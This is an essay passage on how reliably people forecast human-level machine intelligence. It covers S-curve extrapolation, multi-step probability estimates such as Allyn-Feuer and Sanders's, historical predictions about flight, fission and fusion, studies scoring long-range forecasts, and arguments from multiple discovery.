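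We also need the trend to continue. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. Suppose something starts at 1, doubles each year at first and can never exceed a ceiling *L*. The simplest S-curve, which mathematicians call logistic, gives its size after *t* years as

x(*t*) = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ).

While x is small compared with *L*, this is almost the same as 2ᵗ, which is ordinary doubling with no ceiling.

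| Years | Doubling for ever | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, a measurement error of a few per cent could hide the difference between the three curves. After fifteen years, the highest is more than thirty times the lowest. A forecaster who has only the first five years of data can't tell which curve the data follow.

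Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he argues, as Fisher and Severini explain, that another then takes over with a steeper S-curve. For instance, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and computers kept improving. Kurzweil calls the combined pattern of these S-curves a law of accelerating returns, which he traces back to the Big Bang and forward to a Singularity in the mid-2040s.

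Predicting that a new technology will take over from the transistor still means predicting an invention without knowing how it will work. Past replacements are some evidence that more will follow, but there have been few, and nothing guarantees that each new one will arrive in time. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), the latter of whom wrote his doctorate on possible ways around the transistor's limits, see no real successor to it. They expect computer hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. Tenfold improvement every 6.7 years would make it about 170 times as efficient, so they expect progress to continue but slow down somewhat, while Kurzweil expects it to speed up.

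The physicist Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's critics, argues that technological change as a whole follows a single S-curve, and that what looks like endless acceleration is only the curve's lower half. But predictions of a ceiling can also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster had fitted an S-curve to the early growth of internet use in a country and predicted that it would level off at 70 per cent of the population. If use then passed 90 per cent, she would have underestimated growth. Henry Adams, an American historian whom Fisher and Severini discuss, made the opposite mistake. He started from the rate at which coal production was doubling and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

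A trend may continue but measure the wrong thing. Faster chips do not produce software, and in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams the lack of software eventually stops chips from getting faster too. The length of the tasks that AI systems can finish is a much better guide, because it measures what the systems can do. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. This forecast does not require knowing how engineers will achieve the growth. But most of the tasks measured have answers that a computer can check, and the table above applies to this trend as much as to any other.

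### Several routes at once

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise, and counted their number as a further reason for confidence:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks may "wake up" together with their users.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
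- Biologists may improve the human brain itself.

If each of the four routes has a 50 per cent chance of working, and they are independent, so that the failure of one does not make the others less likely to succeed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 94 per cent. A person can be fairly confident that the invention will be made without knowing which method will produce it.

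But different routes to an invention often face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an obstacle that would block every route. The chance that at least one works then cannot be more than 70 per cent, however many routes there are. If each route's 50 per cent chance already accounts for the obstacle, the combined chance for the four routes is just under 70 per cent. If each route has a 50 per cent chance only when there is no obstacle, the combined chance is 0.7 × 0.94, or 66 per cent. The table uses the first assumption, so a single route has the same chance in both columns.

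| Number of routes | Independent | 30% chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

Going from four possible routes to ten removes nearly all the remaining doubt if the routes are independent. If they all face the same obstacle, the extra six reduce the doubt by almost nothing, and a forecaster would do better to find out whether the obstacle is real.

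Vinge says that his first three routes depend on improvements in computer hardware. If there is a 30 per cent chance that hardware stalls, blocking those three but not the biological route, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 84 per cent.

Vinge's list also supports a different conclusion from the one we need, because only the first route produces a machine that can do what humans can. The others produce people with better brains, tools or connections, and Vinge thought that improving people would probably be much easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing. Such people might build the machine sooner, but they might also have less use for it.

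The routes to the machine itself include brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning, and they share more obstacles than Vinge's four do. All of them fail if the brain relies on something that no machine can copy. Any that run on digital computers also fail if Penrose is right about physics. A worldwide ban would presumably cover all of them. In the near future the routes are even less independent, because they compete for the same chips and electricity.

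### Finding a method by trial and error

The researchers might also stumble on a method. Vinge expected that developing the software for an intelligent machine would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and he imagined its makers protesting afterwards that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If inventors work this way, we should not expect them to know the method in advance, so their ignorance is only weak evidence that they will fail.

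Much of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has developed in this way. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network during training. It made training much faster, and engineers soon used it widely. Ioffe and Szegedy thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT made those inputs unstable and found that the technique still worked, which cast doubt on that explanation.

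Trial and error works only if people can tell when they are getting closer. For example, a thief might face a lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, that opens only when every dial is right. Trying one combination a second, he would need about 160 years on average. If each dial clicked at the right number, he could set them one at a time and open the lock in under two minutes. He would understand the lock no better than before, but he could check each dial separately.

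Training gives engineers feedback, like the clicks of the lock. A network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. This may be why AI systems do best at programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and worse at judging philosophical arguments, which a computer can't check. If the remaining parts of human-level work can be learned through small improvements, trial and error will probably find them. If some part gives no such feedback, like the silent lock, engineers could keep improving everything else and never reach it.

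Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, but engineers need a much shorter search. Unlike earlier people who predicted machine intelligence, they already have a procedure that produces more capable systems when given more computing power and data. This is a better reason for confidence than a long list of possible routes. But having a method does not guarantee success, as the promoters of fusion power have found.

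### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster will probably be too confident if they count only the routes to a machine, and can easily be too doubtful if they count only the steps along one route.

Suppose a guest is flying to a wedding. She has to renew her passport, book a flight, wake up on time, catch a train to the airport and so on. If there are ten steps and she has a 90 per cent chance of managing each, multiplying those chances gives her only a 35 per cent chance of arriving. That estimate is too low, since most people who set out for weddings get there. Catching the train isn't necessary, because she can take a taxi if she misses it. The steps also aren't independent, because a person organised enough to renew her passport in good time will probably also set an alarm.

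In their entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They counted physical work among these tasks and required the systems to be in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming all the earlier steps had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

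| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent good, cheap robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| They make enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
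| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The third step lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and think it 80 per cent likely that AGI will need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as many. They also estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect at most a 100-fold improvement, so AGI would usually be affordable only if it needed much less computation than a brain.

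One objection is that the steps are not independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their probabilities gives far too low an answer. Suppose half of possible futures are "fast", with a 95 per cent chance of success at each of ten steps, and half are "slow", with a 25 per cent chance at each. Averaged over both, each step has a 60 per cent chance. Ten independent steps at 60 per cent would all succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time. But all ten succeed 60 per cent of the time in a fast future and almost never in a slow one, so the true chance is about 30 per cent.

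Multiplication still gives the right answer in this example if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Once the first step has succeeded, the future is probably a fast one, so the chance of the second rises to 80 per cent. Once both have succeeded, the chance of the third is 90 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their figures are conditional in this way. If so, they do not need the steps to be independent, and the objection as usually stated fails.

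In a world on course for AGI, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which makes the fifth step more likely. But they also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war, because a rival country might expect to lose its exports and military power soon. Success at one step can therefore make a later one harder, and a critic who mentions only the helpful connections between steps is being as selective as someone who ignores every connection.

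It is harder to say whether anyone can estimate such probabilities well. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AGI exists, learns faster than people, costs less than $25 an hour and has good robots to control. Such a world probably came about because AGI needed little computation, in which case it also needs fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if 100,000 silicon wafers were enough and nearly impossible if a billion were needed. If they did not fully allow for this link between the third and fifth steps, their estimate of 46 per cent is too low. AGI might also help to design the chips and robots, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this would speed things up very much.

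They admit that any calculation with ten steps is "almost fated" to give a low answer. The ten chances must average about 79 per cent to reach 10 per cent overall, and 93 per cent to reach 50. They argue that each step is general enough to cover many different methods, and that missing any one really would prevent transformative AGI by 2043. This is more convincing for cheap computation than for the guest's train, because a guest who misses the train can take a taxi, but cheap computation has no obvious substitute.

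Much of the low figure also comes from the definition. A machine that does nearly all *intellectual* work needs no robots, and it can count as human-level even if it is expensive and rare. Leaving out the steps on cost, robots and mass production raises the result from 0.4 to about 9 per cent, with the other estimates unchanged.

### The same steps in 2026

Three years later, the first two steps look more likely than they did. AI systems can now finish some week-long tasks, and Anthropic's model reportedly writes most of the company's new code. It is less clear whether such systems can learn a new job as people do, through years of feedback on work that computers cannot mark. But even if we treat both steps as certain, the product rises only to 1.7 per cent. Progress in software has therefore not refuted Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because most of their doubt is about the other steps.

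None of the disasters on their list has derailed progress so far. If the risk is spread evenly over the two decades to 2043, about four-fifths of it remains, so the chance of avoiding all five derailments rises from 38 to 45 per cent.

Their estimate for the brain, 10²⁰ operations a second, is roughly what 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023 could do. A system that spends a few hours writing a program for a customer presumably uses far fewer chips. So the brain seems to have been a poor guide to the computation required, at least for this kind of work. This doesn't show that the remaining work will need as little computation, and success at programming is no evidence about robots.

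The following table shows how much each change matters. The first two changes were just described, and the last two use made-up figures.

| Changes, each added to those above it | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Both software steps are certain | 1.7% |
| Only 16 years of possible derailment remain | 2% |
| The chance that it is cheap enough rises from 16% to 60% | 7% |
| The chance of enough chips and electricity rises from 46% to 80% | 13% |

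A reader who changes the figure for cost should probably change the one for chips too, since both depend on how much computation AGI needs. Her final estimate would then be about thirty times the paper's, but she would still consider transformative AGI by 2043 unlikely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AGI possible and likely, and they expect much higher odds after 2043. Sanders worked at OpenAI when they wrote. Their calculation could not easily be turned into an argument that nobody will ever build AGI, because most of its steps concern speed. A depression or a war might delay AGI beyond 2043, but AGI would be ruled out for good only if people kept failing at one or more of the steps forever.

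## How earlier confident predictions turned out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a forecast about 2043, so nobody can check it yet. But people have been predicting inventions for centuries, often without knowing how to make them, and we can look up what happened. The outcomes range from the aeroplane, which arrived much sooner than many experts expected, to the perpetual-motion machine, which cannot exist.

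### Flight and the chain reaction

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. In 1900 everyone could see that birds fly, but nobody yet knew how to control a heavier machine with an engine. Orville Wright later recalled that people generally looked on flight "as an impossibility" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*).

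Some eminent scientists made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have shown that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air, as Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* noted a few years later. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane from wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all of which Newcomb knew about.

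On 9 October 1903, just after a machine built by Samuel Langley had failed to fly, the *New York Times* published an editorial that predicted flight was possible but extremely distant. According to IFLScience's *The New York Times said machines wouldn't fly for a million years*, the writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly well, and ten thousand for a bird with no wings. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes the conclusion that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years. The writer apparently assumed that engineers are a thousand times slower than evolution. Chalmers's evolutionary argument assumes that they are much faster, and in this case they were, since the Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

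In a letter of May 1900, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". But in 1901, when his gliders were performing badly, he told Orville that nobody would fly for 50 years. He recalled this in a 1908 speech, quoted on Great Aviation Quotes. *Time* gives the figure as a thousand years, so we can't be sure what he said. On 17 December 1903 the brothers' best flight lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905, according to *American Heritage*, they had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. Few people knew more about the problem than Wilbur, but if he did say 50 years, he overestimated the wait by a factor of 25.

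The nuclear chain reaction had no known natural example. Physicists in 1933 knew that atomic nuclei contain a great deal of energy, because radium gives some of it off over centuries, but nobody could speed up the process. A year earlier, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used much more energy than it produced. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in such transformations was "talking moonshine".

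The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he thought of a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

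Szilard now had a method in principle, but he did not know which element would work. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent several years testing elements without success. In December 1938 he was so discouraged that he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent for him, that it could let the patent go. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which included Szilard, started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite.

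Rutherford was right about the method he knew, firing protons at lithium, which has never been used to run a power station. But he was wrong to rule out methods he had not thought of. H.G. Wells had no method in mind when he wrote his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933. Wells was right that it would happen and, largely by luck, close to the right date.

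In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago. The lack of a known natural example in 1933 was therefore poor evidence that a chain reaction was impossible.

### Fusion power

The case for fusion power was stronger in 1955 than the case for a nuclear chain reaction had been in 1933. Fusion powers the Sun, and the hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, had shown that people could set it off. Physicists also planned to control it by holding very hot gas in place with magnetic fields. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, predicted that someone would find a method of releasing fusion energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades".

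In 1958 Cockcroft announced that he was 90 per cent certain that neutrons from a British machine called ZETA came from fusion, which briefly made Bhabha look too cautious. The neutrons had another source, and the British withdrew the claim by May. The gas was much harder to contain than physicists had expected, and they kept finding new ways for it to escape as they built larger machines.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers that delivered 2.05 megajoules to a small capsule of fusion fuel, and the fuel released more energy than that, 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the fusion energy was only about 1 per cent of what the experiment used. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules.

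As of late 2026, no fusion power station exists. ITER, an international experimental reactor under construction in France, will never supply electricity. Under the schedule its managers announced in 2024, it will not use its full fuel mixture until 2039. Several private companies have promised to supply electricity from fusion well before then.

Bhabha got the date wrong, and whether he was right about the rest depends on what he meant by a "method". If a brief controlled release of energy is enough, the Joint European Torus in Oxfordshire achieved one in 1991, when it first burned a mix of deuterium and tritium. If fusion must release more energy than the lasers deliver to the target, that first happened in 2022. If the method must solve the world's energy problem for ever, as Bhabha expected fusion to do, nobody has one. Whether forecasts of human-level machine intelligence prove right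 also depends on how they define it.

### Gold, assemblers and perpetual motion

Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn lead into gold. They had no example of one metal becoming another, and their chemical methods could not have worked. By the nineteenth century most chemists had concluded that elements never change. Then in 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that thorium was turning into another element by itself, and Rutherford later turned nitrogen into oxygen.

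Lead has 82 protons in its nucleus and gold has 79, so removing three protons from lead produces gold. This happens at the Large Hadron Collider when two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light. In 2025 physicists there reported that the collider had made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Together they weighed 29 trillionths of a gram, and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second.

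Anyone who predicted in 1600 that people would turn lead into gold was right. But the alchemists wanted to get rich, and mining gold is still far cheaper than making it. In 2025 the start-up Marathon Fusion proposed making gold from mercury as a by-product of fusion power, which might be profitable if the fusion reactors are built.

The engineer Eric Drexler made a more recent prediction of this kind in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost any object by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. His example from nature was the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining amino acids in the order the genes specify.

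Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, he wrote, and an assembler would need a "finger" to control each of them. But the fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

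Drexler replied that ribosomes build things precisely without such fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and make the kinds of things found in living bodies, so they are no evidence that a machine could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler said his machines would work without water and bring molecules together mechanically, as on an assembly line. The ribosome shows that some molecular machines can build things, but Drexler and Smalley were arguing about a machine that could build far more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or proved that one can't be built.

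Inventors have been designing perpetual-motion machines since at least the twelfth century, when the Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel that mercury would keep turning forever. They had no example in nature of anything that does work without using up energy. In 1775, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining such designs. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules these machines out, only in the 1840s, so the Academy had to rely largely on the long record of failure and what was then known of mechanics.

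The Academy was right about perpetual motion, but people had also failed for centuries to fly with artificial wings, so a long record of failure could not show which machine was impossible. Birds were evidence that flight was possible, and physicists later established laws that rule out perpetual motion.

### Counting hits and misses

To find out how often predictions come true, someone has to score a complete set of forecasts, not just the famous ones. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that few people have done this for forecasts of ten years or more, and that all their studies have serious limitations.

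In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the judges used a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 per cent passed. The most accurate included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the least accurate. The futurist Andy Hines later rated the same list and, according to his blog Hinesight, got much the same result.

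Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that made these innovations very likely. They may not have meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true, but Muehlhauser finds a clue to their confidence in a list of 25 "less likely" innovations on the same pages. They called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83 per cent, so anything they thought more likely than all 25 must have been above that.

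Some predictions failed because people didn't want the technology, even though it could have been made. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives the example of fully automated grocery shops. He adds that someone who projected the progress of 1966 forward would have expected too much in transport, medicine and new materials, and too little only in electronics. Albright's results fit this. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, so accuracy in the other fields combined must have been below the overall 45 per cent.

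An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared predictions by Americans with what happened later and found similar results. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so, and technical experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution about claims to know both that human-level machines will arrive and what they will do to society.

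### "Whether" and "when"

People often say it is easier to predict whether something will happen than when. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found some support for this among experts. Events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen, but forecasts based on numerical trends predicted dates more accurately. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a larger follow-up verified 1,055 forecasts, and those based on trends again did better than those based on opinion.

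The most detailed figures come from *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covers forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They could check 435, and left 12 with extreme errors out of the statistics.

In Mullins's study, a forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted time. Bhabha predicted in 1955 that a method for controlled fusion would be found within 20 years, so by this rule the method had to appear between 1969 and 1981. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The real forecasts succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and those about technology 37 per cent. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as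 those for ten, but they had a wider margin, since a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count.

Of the 423 events in the statistics, 236 (56 per cent) happened at some point, and 152 (36 per cent) happened on time. The second figure could never have been higher than the first, because an event can't happen on time without happening, so the gap between them doesn't show that "whether" is easier to predict than "when". A fairer measure is the share of the 236 events that happened on time, which is 64 per cent. By that measure, the forecasters were no worse at predicting when events would happen than at predicting which ones would.

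But this comparison changes over time, because any of the other 187 events may still happen, and nearly all of them would now be late. If half of them did happen, the share of predicted events that had happened would rise to 78 per cent, and the share of those that had happened on time would fall to 46 per cent. Predicting whether an event will happen therefore looks easier the longer we wait, partly because a prediction without a deadline can turn from a failure into a success but not the other way round.

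Mullins's results also conflict with those of Fye and colleagues on expert forecasts. Only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted ever happened, the lowest share for any method. However, nearly all of those forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low share may reflect RAND's panel more than experts in general.

### Strict and generous marking

A forecaster's score also depends heavily on who marks it. Ray Kurzweil's admirers say his predictions are 86 per cent accurate. The programmer Dan Luu marked the same list of predictions and scored it at 7 per cent. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, the best score among the well-known futurists whose predictions were precise enough to mark. The scores were this low even though Luu gave credit when an event happened for a different reason from the one predicted.

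Luu traces many of Kurzweil's errors to his habit of assuming that growth will continue and speed up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual rate in the United States was about 0.2 years per year.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued more carefully. He said that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the petrol engine, because steam could have powered it, but that nobody could reasonably have predicted radio so early. This distinction is sensible, and it matches the argument that several routes could lead to machine intelligence. But it did not help him choose which predictions to make. He expected many colonies in space by about 2010, and Luu could not find any of his checkable predictions that had come true.

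Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, gives a more favourable assessment in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and used only their non-fiction. A research firm, Arb, found and scored hundreds of their predictions, most of them for 30 or more years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Asimov impressed Karnofsky because his correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. Karnofsky thinks that if casual guesses do this well, careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

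Luu and Karnofsky looked at different people, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They also disagree about what counts as a good score, which depends on how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of the bets he has settled, which Luu attributes mainly to his betting against other people's rash predictions. A forecaster who predicted only near-certain events could do equally well. Asimov's 50 per cent is hard to judge because nobody recorded at the time how likely other people thought his predictions were.

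Luu found that the best forecasters, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, knew their subjects in depth, but Wise found that expertise hardly mattered. Luu admits that he picked the good forecasters from memory, which tends to favor experts who turned out to be right.

### Which cases to count

The same problem of memory affects the famous stories. Business Jet Traveler's list of aviation predictions includes only bad ones. Suppose experts have called 200 ideas impossible and were right about 190. Writers retell all ten mistakes, because they are funny, but only ten of the correct verdicts. A reader who knows only these 20 stories will think experts are wrong half the time when they call something impossible, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

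People who argue that human-level machine intelligence is inevitable often cite Rutherford and the *New York Times*, which both dismissed technologies that were later built. These examples are real, but people rarely mention the scientists who doubted human hibernation in 1967 and have so far been right. Sceptics can be just as selective if they cite only fusion power, which has taken much longer than predicted.

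Even with a complete record, we would have to decide which past cases to compare human-level machine intelligence with. An insurance company faces the same difficulty when estimating how likely a 20-year-old ambulance driver is to crash. Young drivers crash often and professional drivers rarely, and she belongs to both groups. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it arises because nearly every case belongs to many reference classes.

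The six technologies show how easily the choice can mislead.

| Technology | Natural example known when people predicted it? | Has anyone made it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Yes, birds | Yes |
| Nuclear chain reaction | No | Yes |
| Fusion power station | Yes, the Sun | No |
| Gold from lead | No | Yes, but not worth doing |
| Molecular assembler | Yes, the ribosome | No |
| Perpetual-motion machine | No | No, and it is impossible |

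One of the three technologies with a known natural example exists, as do two of the three without one. This difference isn't evidence that a natural example makes success less likely, because six cases picked for their contrasts can show what kinds of outcome are possible but not how often each occurs.

Albright's hundred forecasts are a better source, because Kahn and Wiener chose them before anyone knew the results. Human-level machine intelligence could fit into two classes of forecast. It would presumably run on computers, and about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication came true by the deadline. But many of those predicted only more or cheaper versions of things that already existed, such as computers in offices. If a thinking machine still needs a fundamental discovery, it may have more in common with the forecast of human hibernation. Forecasts outside computing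 succeeded less than 45 per cent of the time, which we can treat as 40 per cent.

Someone who knew nothing else would therefore give human-level machine intelligence either an 80 or a 40 per cent chance, depending on its class, of arriving within 33 years, the period Kahn and Wiener looked ahead. Giving the classes equal weight would make it 60 per cent. None of these figures is close to certainty, and all three may be too high, because Kahn and Wiener listed only innovations they already considered very likely.

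Evidence about the machine itself can reduce the difference. Suppose she learns something ten times as likely if the machine will arrive within that period as if it won't, perhaps that AI systems can do a week's work unaided. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises from 80 to 98 per cent, or from 40 to 87 per cent. If the news is only twice as likely, the estimates rise to 89 and 57 per cent, and the choice of class still matters a great deal. The researchers in the Cybernews poll who think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough have a reason to start from the lower figure, even if they expect the breakthrough soon.

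## Would someone always have invented it?

Kahn and Wiener's list shows how often forecasts came true, but not why. One explanation is that an invention arrives once its prerequisites exist, regardless of who is working on it. Nobody could have made a telescope before there were good lenses, and once there were, somebody was bound to line two of them up. If all inventions come about this way, a forecaster can predict human-level machine intelligence without knowing who will build it or how, as long as she knows that its prerequisites will someday be in place.

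The main evidence for this view is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently discover or invent the same thing. If several people reach it at about the same time, losing one of them would make little difference.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases of two or more people independently making the same invention or discovery. For example, five men each claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently put electric motors on the railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place, although nobody can know them in advance.

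The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases and went further, arguing that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once, which he called singletons, are the exceptions that need explaining. Many singletons would have become multiples if other researchers had not stopped when they learned they had rivals. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for instance, dropped a set of questions when he saw other people pursuing them, so any discoveries he might have made are not counted. Merton did attach conditions, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

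The technology writer Kevin Kelly later gathered many more cases in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009). Four people discovered sunspots in 1611, and historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Edison. Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear scientists apart. Six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each worked out the formula that shows whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. If one team had missed it, the other five would still have found it. But all six started from the published discovery that neutrons split uranium, so they had the most important prerequisite.

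### The case from history for full automation

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use this kind of evidence to argue that AI systems will inevitably replace people in virtually all jobs. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by advertising for software engineers. The company can presumably recruit engineers more easily if they believe that refusing would change nothing. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

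Barnett and colleagues claim that people will develop much the same technologies, in much the same order and by much the same means, whatever anyone chooses now. They begin with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

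They then compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, who met in 1519 after their ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Both peoples had irrigation, rectangular street grids, the number zero, currency, monarchs, tax collectors and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Their most recent example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. They add that people cannot give up a technology that offers a large enough advantage, and cite nuclear weapons in support.

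Hall and Héroult are a safer example than the telephone, because Bell and Gray may not have worked independently. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* mentions a biographer of Bell who thinks that Gray had heard rumours of Bell's plans. Writers also disagree about who filed first. Barnett and colleagues put Bell's application fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, while Kelly says Gray filed three hours before Bell.

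GPT-4 is very weak evidence that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites, because Barnett and colleagues started with a finished invention and worked backwards to the last thing it needed. Anyone who does this will often find a short gap between the two. A proper test would also include times when the prerequisites were in place and no invention followed.

### Apples and blindfolds

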